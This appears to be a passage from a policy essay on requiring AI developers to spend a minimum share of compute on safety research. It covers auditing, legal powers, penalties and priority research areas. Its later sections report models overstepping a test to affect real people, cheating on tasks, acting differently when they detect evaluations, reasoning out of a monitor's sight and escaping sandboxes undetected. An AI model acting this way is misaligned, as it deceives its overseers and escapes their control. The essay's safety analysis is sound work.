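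A floor of one-third of R&D compute works better here. If the compute comes from capability research, the first developer needs 4.7 more units for safety research and the second needs 19.3. Some compute is still wasted, because ten developers may each have to study the same problem. The AI Futures Project's plan would reduce this waste by letting companies donate the compute to safety non-profits instead.

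IFP proposes shifting resources only when automated AI research becomes too risky, which would avoid a permanent percentage. The government would set a threshold for each dangerous kind of research, and a company that crossed one could move its chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. This would cost little if the dangers never appear, which should appeal to people who doubt them. But safety research takes time, and a company that starts only after crossing a threshold may not have results in time.

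The AI Futures Project also thinks a limit on risk would be better than a fixed compute share if regulators could enforce it well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. With a fixed share, most of the extra time comes early, when models are still fairly weak. A fixed share also gives a company no reason to withdraw a model that it catches misbehaving.

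The group accepts that risk limits have weaknesses. A government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a compute share that applies to every company. Companies might also neglect research that would only be useful years later, because assessors would look at near-term risk. A safety floor would address this, so there is a good case for having both.

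Developers may also treat a required minimum as a maximum. Suppose four developers of equal size spend 2%, 4%, 6% and 12% of their research compute on safety, and a new law requires at least 5%. The first two have to spend more, but investors in the other two may ask why they spend more than the law requires. If all four settle at 5%, the average falls from 6% to 5%, even though every company complies.

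No frontier developer has worked under such a floor, so nobody knows how likely this is. Companies that do safety research because customers want it would have no reason to cut back. But the largest spender in the example might be spending partly for its reputation, and a legal standard could make 5% look respectable. Publishing each company's actual share would help, because any cut would then be public. A law could also forbid sharp reductions from one year to the next, although companies might then hesitate to increase spending.

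### The lead over China

The most politically influential objection is that a minimum safety research requirement would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on. This objection applies only if developers take the compute from capability research. If they use compute that would otherwise serve customers, they lose some revenue but capability research continues at the same pace.

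A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examines what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones. The true gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models internal before releasing them.

China stays that close partly by following American developers. Chinese companies distil American models by training on their answers, and they benefit when research methods and training data become cheaper or leak. IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation removes about half of that lead. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow at all.

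The larger gap matters because a country that catches up no longer has a leader to follow. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would close the first six or seven months of the gap more easily than the rest. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on American compute to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. It also points out that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of its compute sets a company back less than one might expect.

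These estimates allow a rough check on the proposed floors. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so a 13-month lead implies a little over three months for each halving of compute, close to the 4.1 months in Gan's model. On either method, a safety floor of 25% taken from capability research would set American developers back two to three months. The AI Futures Project's full package, including the customer minimum, would set them back about seven to ten months. The 25% floor would leave most of today's lead intact, but the full package could use it up. The case for the package would then depend on the much less certain claim that China would struggle to go further alone.

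That claim rests on little evidence, because IFP had to base its estimate of distillation on a few examples. American companies are also now trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data lost this way by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its coding work, because customers can still see the actions it takes on their computers. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind, which gives the United States more room to set a floor on safety research. But slowing American research would then no longer slow Chinese research.

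Some commentators think the worry about losing the race with China is exaggerated. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years, and argues that safety rules have too small an effect to matter. This argument is convincing for rules about testing and disclosure, but less convincing for a rule that moves a third of R&D compute to safety research.

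The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If China can steal a model soon after it exists, building it three months earlier gives the United States little advantage. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely, and notes that the developers could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked close. A law could let the regulator reduce the required amount of safety research if the American lead became too small. The regulator would need a trusted measure of that lead, because without one developers would always have a reason to claim that China was about to overtake them.

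## Checking compliance and the limits of legal power

A safety floor sets the minimum share of a developer's total resources that must go to safety research. An inspector can check the total against outside evidence, but depends much more on the company's own records and labels to check how much went to safety.

### What an inspector can observe

Total compute is the hardest figure to falsify. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* points out that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed. The companies that sell, rent and power those chips also keep records. Anthropic has promised at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. An inspector could compare these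 suppliers' bills with Anthropic's own count, so Anthropic could hide a large block of chips only with a supplier's help. The public can't make this comparison because Anthropic redacted a total for its commitments from its published prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. An inspector inside the company can tell the two apart more easily, because customers have accounts and most pay bills. If a company claims that half its compute serves customers, but its sales and free users account for only a third, the inspector knows to look further.

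| Evidence | What an inspector can confirm | What depends on the company's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and suppliers' bills | Total compute | Very little |
| Customer accounts and revenue | Roughly how much compute serves customers | Whether a "customer" is really a research partner |
| Job records | Who ran a program, when and on which chips | Whether the program was safety research |
| Budgets | Total spending | How much of the shared costs to charge to safety |
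| Staff time | Who works at the company | How people divide their week between projects |
| Publications | That the work exists and what it found | How much compute went into it |

A minimum requirement for compute is easier to police than one for money or staff. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

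### An audit of a 5% floor

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has proposed regular reports on how much compute each company gives to AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors to verify them. Under the proposal in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the auditors would have to confirm both that the company uses the compute they can see as it claims and that it has no other compute.

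*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) turns this into a procedure. For example, an auditor might apply it to a developer that must devote 5% of its compute to safety research and claims to have devoted 6%.

The auditor first counts the developer's chips and finds 540,000 Nvidia H100s and 200,000 Google TPUv7s. A TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts it as 2.3 H100s. The developer therefore has the equivalent of 1 million H100s, or 336 million H100-hours over two weeks, and its 5% floor is 16.8 million H100-hours. If the law counted chips without converting them, the developer could meet the floor with 37,000 H100s, or 3.7% of its computing power.

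Next, the auditor checks that the records account for every hour. Dean and Larsen would have the company log each research job's owner, chips, time, code and data, and link the job to any other jobs or AI agents it started. Logged hours plus idle hours should add up to 336 million. In their sample disclosure, 7% of compute is idle because chips are spare, out of order or not yet in service. Idle chips should stay in the total, or the company could lower its floor by reporting busy chips as idle.

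Hidden compute matters less under a floor on safety research than under a cap on capability research, which is the policy Lifland mainly has in mind. A company under a cap could do all its forbidden work on hidden chips. Under a 5% floor, a company that hid 20 million hours of compute would avoid only 1 million hours of safety research, which is hardly worth the risk.

The auditor also has to decide how much compute to count as part of a project. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything upstream of a finished system, not just the final training run. For a safety project, this would sensibly include failed runs and data preparation. But the training of a company's main model is upstream of nearly all its research, so the company could use the same principle to count its next flagship model towards the floor. The safety total therefore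 has to exclude anything that also serves capability research.

The auditor then checks the 20 million hours that the developer has labelled as safety research. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the safety compute is mislabelled, the auditor will find at least one mislabelled project in a sample of 30 about 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth is mislabelled, the chance drops to 45%. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises every mislabelled project in the sample.

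Regulators need to decide in advance whether some categories of work count as safety research. In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, 4% of compute goes to research with little effect on capabilities and another 4% to programs that watch for misuse. Running those programs is mitigation, so it shouldn't count as research. A company that counted both would report 8% instead of 4%.

If the auditor rejects 2.5 million hours of routine product training and 1 million hours of work that the developer never published, 16.5 million hours remain. That is 4.9% of the total, 300,000 hours short of the requirement. Dean and Larsen envisage a disclosure every two weeks, but a law should judge compliance over a longer period because large experiments come in bursts.

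They also argue that their basic method would fail against companies with strong reasons to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% of total compute. That error would be tolerable for a rule that cut capability research from 66% of compute to 20%, as in one of their examples, but it would be larger than an entire 5% floor. Auditing a small floor means measuring a smaller quantity more precisely. The publication rule described earlier helps because the auditor can concentrate on matching published projects to their job records.

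More elaborate technology might let auditors verify computations without seeing trade secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes taps on a data centre's network that feed a sealed environment, which releases only information both sides agreed on beforehand. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that such tools aren't ready to deploy. The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic rule can do without them if auditors work inside the companies, and that if penalties are harsh enough, it might be sufficient to interview whistleblowers and protect them legally.

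A research mandate would need to give auditors a legal right of access. METR's employee-level access to Anthropic is voluntary, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post objected that a company could withdraw such access as soon as an audit looked likely to constrain its training. Another commenter pointed to banking, where the law gives examiners access that a bank can't really refuse.

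### Requiring disclosure before any minimum

Lifland would start with verified disclosure because nearly every proposal to restrain AI research depends on the same records. This argument is at least as strong for a safety floor, since legislators lack a baseline for choosing a percentage and a year or two of audited figures would supply one. The audits would also show how often companies and auditors disagree about what counts as safety research, before any penalties depend on that classification.

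Anthropic's self-reported figures show how much room there is for disagreement. Besides the 6% mentioned earlier, the company reported that safety work got 12% of the research compute that AI agents directed in the same week, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A company free to choose between such figures would advertise the higher one. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor measurements like these.

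Disclosure also has little downside if fears about AI prove exaggerated. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues count transparency among the measures worth taking even if automated AI research turns out to be harmless.

An audit may work well only while companies have no reason to cheat, so waiting through two years of honest reports would not prove that the system could enforce a floor. In an August post, the AI Futures Project preferred to pilot the requirements themselves, and described a safety minimum of 5–20% as the pilot with "the greatest direct benefits".

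A law could require disclosure immediately and set a date for a 5% floor to take effect. It should not base the floor on companies' first reports, because that would give them a reason to report as little safety research as possible.

### Three ways to meet a floor on paper

The easiest way to evade a floor is to describe product work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, design a definition to withstand such relabeling. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. The equivalent rule for a floor is that work doesn't count toward it if it is unclear whether the work is safety research.

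This strictness penalises genuine safety research that resembles product work. If auditors wrongly reject a fifth of such research, a company has to do 6.25 units for 5 to count. Researchers may also start to favour the work auditors accept most readily, which may not be the most useful.

A company can also meet its quota with experiments that nobody needs. Near the end of a quarter, it might run the same honesty test a hundred times on every past version of its model. This work is safety research and the company can publish all of it, so a stricter definition would not help. Scholars at the Institute for Law & AI use the term "governance misspecification" for the general problem, in which a rule relies on a measurable proxy that stops working as intended.

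The waste saves skilled researchers' time but no compute, because the company has to use the hours on safety anyway. Companies are therefore most tempted to waste compute when a floor rises faster than they can hire. Legislators could let companies carry a shortfall into the next quarter or donate unused hours to non-profits. But carrying hours forward delays research, and a non-profit may struggle to use a large block of compute at short notice. Outside scientists could instead review the biggest experiments in advance, but this would take weeks and give the reviewers some control over the company's methods.

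Moving capability research to another company is harder to detect. Suppose a developer uses 45 units of compute for customers, 50 for capability research and 5 for safety. A 10% floor would require it to add 5 units for safety. If it first moves 40 units of capability research to a partner that the law doesn't cover, its total falls to 60 and its floor to 6, so it has to add only 1.

Potential partners have plenty of chips. In May the world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, most of them outside frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A partner could generate training data for the developer, just as customers could under the customer minimum. Developers can also build on an existing model by distilling or enlarging it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines both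 techniques as ways around compute thresholds. If a partner trained the original model, much of the compute would appear in the partner's accounts.

The remedy is to count compute that anyone uses on the developer's behalf, which follows from the principle of counting everything upstream. Cloud companies could help enforce this. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that these companies could probably detect customers who split up their work to avoid regulation.

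But auditors would then need records from firms that the mandate doesn't otherwise cover. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, already attacks Dario Amodei's plans for compulsory audits and risk assessments as "regulatory capture", because big developers can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't. Exempting contracts below a minimum size would spare most small suppliers. Privacy is also a problem, because some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, so an auditor can't tell whether one of them is quietly producing training data. Ending that service would solve this, but it would hurt customers with a good reason to want it, such as hospitals.

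### Federal and state power

No federal statute clearly lets an agency dictate how a company divides its compute. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to regulate certain transactions with a foreign connection during a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this power does not include tariffs. A rule about an American company's research on its own chips would have even less support in the Act's text.

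The Defense Production Act is a somewhat better candidate, because it lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. During the Korean War the government used the Act to ration steel, copper and aluminium, which limited what civilian industries could make. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post therefore overstates a little in objecting that Congress designed the Act to make factories produce more, so using it to hold back data centres would reverse its purpose. But the Korean War rationing served arms production, and officials would have to explain how published alignment research serves national defence.

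They would also have to overcome the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general power over pollution to make the electricity industry shift from coal to other sources. An agency that used a general emergency power to shift compute from products to safety research would risk the same ruling.

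In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to send Anthropic a private letter restricting foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, and the model was offline three days after its launch, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The government can therefore act quickly on access to a model, but restricting access gives officials no say over how the company uses the chips this frees.

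Existing law offers more support for requiring disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports about their business. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on large training runs under the Defense Production Act, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Agencies could therefore start collecting compute figures while Congress debates a minimum level of safety research.

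A new statute could create the missing authority, but that could take years. The same reader estimates four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule, including 12 to 24 months for an agency to draft the rule and answer public comments. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Congress could save time by writing the first percentage into the statute. The statute should also expressly authorise the agency to define "safety research", because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).

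Companies can't easily avoid the problem by agreeing on a floor among themselves. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. A law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. An agreement that didn't limit capability research would carry less risk, but companies that jointly diverted compute from customers would still be restricting output.

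States have broader powers than federal agencies because they don't need a grant of authority from Congress. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. California could similarly require a minimum amount of safety research from any developer that sells AI models to Californians. A developer can't do 5% more safety research for one state only, so the rule would in effect be national. The ruling leaves companies some room to argue that the rule's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its benefits to California.

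Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. According to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic's October draft would have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, get independent evaluations or report incidents. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made its pre-emption permanent and given enforcement to one Commerce Department official. thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that nobody else could have acted if that official did nothing.

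Trahan's revision of the bill has since reduced the threat to any minimum California sets for safety research. Even if a federal law has no clause overriding state laws, a court will set aside a state law if nobody can comply with both. For example, if Congress reserved 70% of compute for customers and California required 35% for safety research, nobody could comply with both because the total would be 105%.

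### Free speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most tolerant of requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service, under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The share of its chips that a company gives to safety research is factual, but what counts as safety research is controversial. A law would be legally safer if it defined safety research and required companies to report only the share.

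Requiring a company to explain its views is riskier. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and other disputed categories. A rule requiring developers to explain why their research protects humanity could be challenged on the same grounds.

A duty to publish papers and code goes further still. An appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and research papers are clearly speech. The AI Futures Project's option of donating compute to non-profits would help, because a company that did not want to publish could comply by donating instead. If publication were the only way to comply, the government would need a much stronger justification.

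In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay for destroying them by making them public. Monsanto lost its claim over data it had submitted knowing that the government might disclose it, because it had accepted that condition in return for permission to sell pesticides. A publication rule that applied only to future research would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that covered past research.

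Some precedents are a concern for regulators. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary commerce as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that threatened to reveal the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes. Under a safety floor, by contrast, the developer chooses which research to count, so it can keep its most valuable secrets out of the published share. This choice is the rule's best defence in court, but it also lets companies avoid the most relevant experiments.

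Supporters of openness can point out that companies used to publish much more. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and training in detail in 2020. But the commercial stakes were far smaller then, so a company could reasonably argue that the same disclosure would hurt its business more today.

### Penalties

Fixed fines are too small to deter companies as large as Anthropic. California's SB 53 limits them to $1 million per violation. At its rate for the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $17.9 billion a year on compute, and one percent of that is about $180 million. A company of that size could fall one percentage point short of the required share, pay a $1 million fine and still save about $179 million.

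The July FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million a year if a court treated a shortfall as one continuous violation. That is more than a company would save by falling up to about two points short of the floor. It would not be enough if the shortfall were larger or if auditors caught only some shortfalls. A company that expects to be caught half the time will be deterred only by a fine of at least twice what it saves, so the fine should rise with both the size of the shortfall and the difficulty of detecting it.

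Losing permission to release a model is a far heavier penalty. Amodei has suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, and Axios reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. But these powers are meant for dangerous models, and a company can miss its research quota while its current model is harmless. A month without sales would cost Anthropic about $2.7 billion at its revenue for the first half of 2026. A regulator would hesitate to impose that loss over a shortfall of 0.1 percentage points, and the company would know it. A ban on releases would also let the company keep using the model internally, where some of the worst risks arise.

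Anthropic's draft would make such orders harder to obtain. Wiblin reports that the government would have to convince a court of an imminent risk, and that each order would expire after 45 days. A missed research quota would almost certainly not count as an imminent risk.

If a company pays its shortfall into a research fund, the research still happens, but the price is hard to set. Chips are scarcer than money, so a company would happily pay the market price for the missing hours and keep its chips, while the fund might have money but no chips to buy.

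The law should therefore make a company that falls short provide compute to outside researchers, at a rate that leaves it worse off than if it had complied. At 1.5 hours for each missing hour, the developer in the audit would owe 450,000 H100-hours for its 300,000-hour shortfall. However, outside researchers would usually run their experiments on weaker models than the company's own staff could use. California legislators would also want to draft the requirement as a penalty for breaking the law, because a court might call it a tax if it looked like an optional way to comply, and a tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

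False reports deserve harsher treatment than honest shortfalls because the system depends on accurate records. Dean and Larsen would put the disclosures into each company's SB 53 framework first and move them into its financial filings as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully once misreporting carries real liability. If a listed company such as Anthropic makes a materially false filing, shareholders can sue, and executives who knowingly certify false financial reports can go to prison.

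## Which research areas to name

If a law sets only how much developers must spend on safety research, they can spend it on research that helps their products. Naming research areas is one way to prevent this, but naming a bad area wastes scarce researchers and compute as much as naming none.

### Three criteria

An area is worth naming if it meets three criteria:

- **Neglect:** companies do too little of the research when the law leaves them alone.
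- **Access:** the research needs something only developers have, such as unreleased models, training records or logs of real use.
- **Recognisable progress:** a competent outsider can tell whether the research has achieved anything.

The mandate adds research only to the extent that it names areas developers neglect. If a developer already uses 3 units of compute to make its coding assistant more reliable, and the law names reliability, that existing work counts for 3 units of a 5-unit floor.

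An area that fails the access criterion may still deserve money, but public grants would usually be a better way to fund it. Take the mathematical problem of how a person could check the work of a more capable AI. A mandate would make each developer hire theorists, probably from universities, and an auditor would have to check their work. A grant agency could choose the best applicants from anywhere and require them to publish, and it wouldn't have to worry that they were secretly improving a product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant programme of this kind, the Alignment Project. In February 2026 AISI announced its first 60 grants and total funding of £27 million, or at most £450,000 per project on average.

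Developers can also give outside researchers access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, who will see some of its model checkpoints, source code and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. If such arrangements became routine, a law could require companies to admit publicly funded researchers, and it would need to mandate research in fewer areas.

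Legislators should apply the progress criterion loosely, because a strict reading would push companies towards whatever is easiest to measure. An area should meet it if researchers can run a test with a known answer, for example by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether a new method finds it.

### Alignment

The open problem in alignment is to make a model do what its developer intends in situations that its training did not cover. AISI saw such a failure while testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, giving it internet access and turning off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

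Some alignment problems are shrinking without a mandate. The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on a task instead of doing it, across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Claude models, and 10% or more for models from Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and others. At 4.1%, an agent that had 50 such opportunities a day would still cheat about twice a day. But customers notice cheating, and the leading companies have clearly worked on it, so a mandate would mainly affect the companies that are behind.

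Companies have less reason to study misbehaviour that customers never see. Theoretical work on such misbehaviour fails the access criterion because the Alignment Project's grantees can do it. Finding out which part of training made Mythos 5 overstep its instructions meets the criterion, because it requires Anthropic's training records and the ability to retrain the model. Researchers can also recognise progress by changing the suspected cause, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour disappears. The law should therefore name research into the causes of observed misbehaviour, which is a much narrower area than "alignment".

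### Evaluation research

Developers rely on tests to find out whether alignment has worked, but models increasingly recognise these tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded in February that this had made it harder to test models reliably before release. Anthropic's later measurements are worse. The company uses tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test shaped one of its choices. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

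Models don't always mention what they have noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports AISI's comparison of two versions of Claude Opus. The newer version remarked during a test that it was being tested 2.3% of the time, down from 11% for the older one. But when asked afterwards, it identified the test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. A developer that counted only the remarks made during tests would have thought the newer model was less aware of being tested.

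How much this distorts test results is unclear. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% when its reasoning did not. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI found that six of its models expressed the same suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it examined from real use of its coding agent.

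To combine the two results roughly, suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 60% of test runs and 10% of real use, and that this suspicion causes the whole difference *SayDo* found.

Unsafe in tests: 0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 39% = 30%

Unsafe in real use: 0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 39% = 37.5%

The test would then understate the danger by a fifth. But the assumption about cause may well be wrong. Models might be more suspicious of the tasks they find easier to refuse, and *A Model Organism* cites experiments on open models in which adding or removing stated suspicion barely changed the answers. Tests can also overstate the danger. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark whose authors include UK government researchers, notes that a model may behave badly because it has realized that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

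*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concludes that developers should limit their safety claims to the conditions they tested. It cites training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

The neglected part of evaluation research is measuring how a model's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in real use. AISI, METR, Apollo, universities and the developers all do evaluation research, and outsiders can test any model that is on sale. But only the developer has the usage logs needed for this comparison, and a company gains little from finding that its own reassuring results are unreliable. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often its model recognises tests but hardly anything about how this changes the model's behaviour.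 Progress would be easy to recognise, because a better test predicts real behaviour more accurately.

### Keeping written reasoning readable

Most advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the chain of thought, which people or other models can read for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written jointly by researchers from rival companies, universities and institutes, calls this opportunity for monitoring "fragile" and asks developers to consider it when designing models. The open problem is how to keep the text informative as models learn to do without it.

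In December 2026 AISI published results from its testing of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in these tests GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing anything down. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best result was on problems that would take about six.

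In another of the institute's experiments, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes were roughly 16% of the total. The version AISI tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so monitoring still works fairly well, but the institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

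An OpenAI study from November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why. It examined two abilities that make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models got better at unwritten reasoning as their basic training made them better at predicting text, and some changes to their architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

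This area meets the neglect criterion more clearly than any other, because companies can profit from making reasoning less readable. GPT-6 Astra passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes each word. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, this appears to make a model smarter and cheaper to run, but probably also less transparent. OpenAI replies that the depth of computation behind each word is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In October the company fired three safety researchers, including the two who led the 2025 paper. The three believe their campaign to preserve readable reasoning contributed to the firings, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

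Outsiders can do part of the research. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) used a family of looped models called Ouro to study how repeated layers affect monitoring, and checked that shorter reasoning did not explain the changes. But nobody outside OpenAI can retrain Astra without the loops to see what difference they make. Customers often can't even read a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI gives them summaries and that Anthropic's newest models omit the reasoning by default. OpenAI temporarily restricted even AISI, asking it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

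Progress in chain-of-thought monitoring is also recognisable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a chain of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each, so a regulator could see which condition had weakened. The amount of visible text alone would be a poor measure. Exame reports that in one of AISI's simulations, a monitoring model missed 19% of violations when it saw only the agent's actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why, but a plausible excuse in the reasoning could have misled the monitor.

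Even so, a company could meet its research duty by carefully studying how a new architecture makes reasoning unreadable and publishing the result, and then adopt the architecture anyway. Requiring research in this area would produce knowledge, but a legislator who wanted readable models would also need a rule about design.

### Interpretability

If models stop writing down their reasoning, overseers will have to examine their internal activity instead. OpenAI is already investigating monitors that do this, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Turning interpretability research into practical supervision tools remains an open problem. According to Understanding AI, the research has taught researchers a lot about how models work but has produced few practical techniques for controlling them.

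Anthropic, Google DeepMind and some start-ups have large interpretability teams. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four new assessors, will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models during training. Much of interpretability fails the access criterion because academics can develop methods on open models, but they can't find out whether those methods still work on the newest model.

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. This shows how much access matters, and that researchers can measure progress by testing whether their methods find a flaw planted on purpose. A law could name this kind of test, applied to interpretability methods on a company's largest models, as a required research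 area, while grants fund some of the development of new methods.

### Security

Security research aims to stop outsiders from stealing or hijacking a model, and to stop the model from breaking into other systems. Recent attacks show why it is needed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received reports of more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI invited METR to investigate.

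But security is the least neglected of the five areas. A model is its developer's most valuable possession, so every developer has a security team, and a large industry sells protection to everyone else. Much of the remaining weakness exists because developers don't apply known methods, and the remedy for that is a security standard with penalties.

Containment, which means keeping a model inside its sandbox, is worth naming as a research area. Research is missing on dangers that come from the developer's own models. A sandbox that holds this year's model may not hold next year's, and only the developer can test it before anyone else is at risk. Progress is also easy to judge, because a test shows whether the model got out.

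| Area | Neglect | Access | Recognisable progress | What to name in a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Partly | For training experiments | Hard, except for observed failures | Causes of observed misbehaviour |
| Evaluation research | Partly | For usage logs and internals | Yes | Differences between tests and real use |
| Readable reasoning | Strongly | Mostly | Yes, with several indicators | Effects of design and training on monitoring |
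| Interpretability | Partly | For the newest models | Yes, with planted flaws | Whether methods work on the largest models |
| Security | Little | For unreleased models | Yes | Containment |

### What existing priority lists recommend

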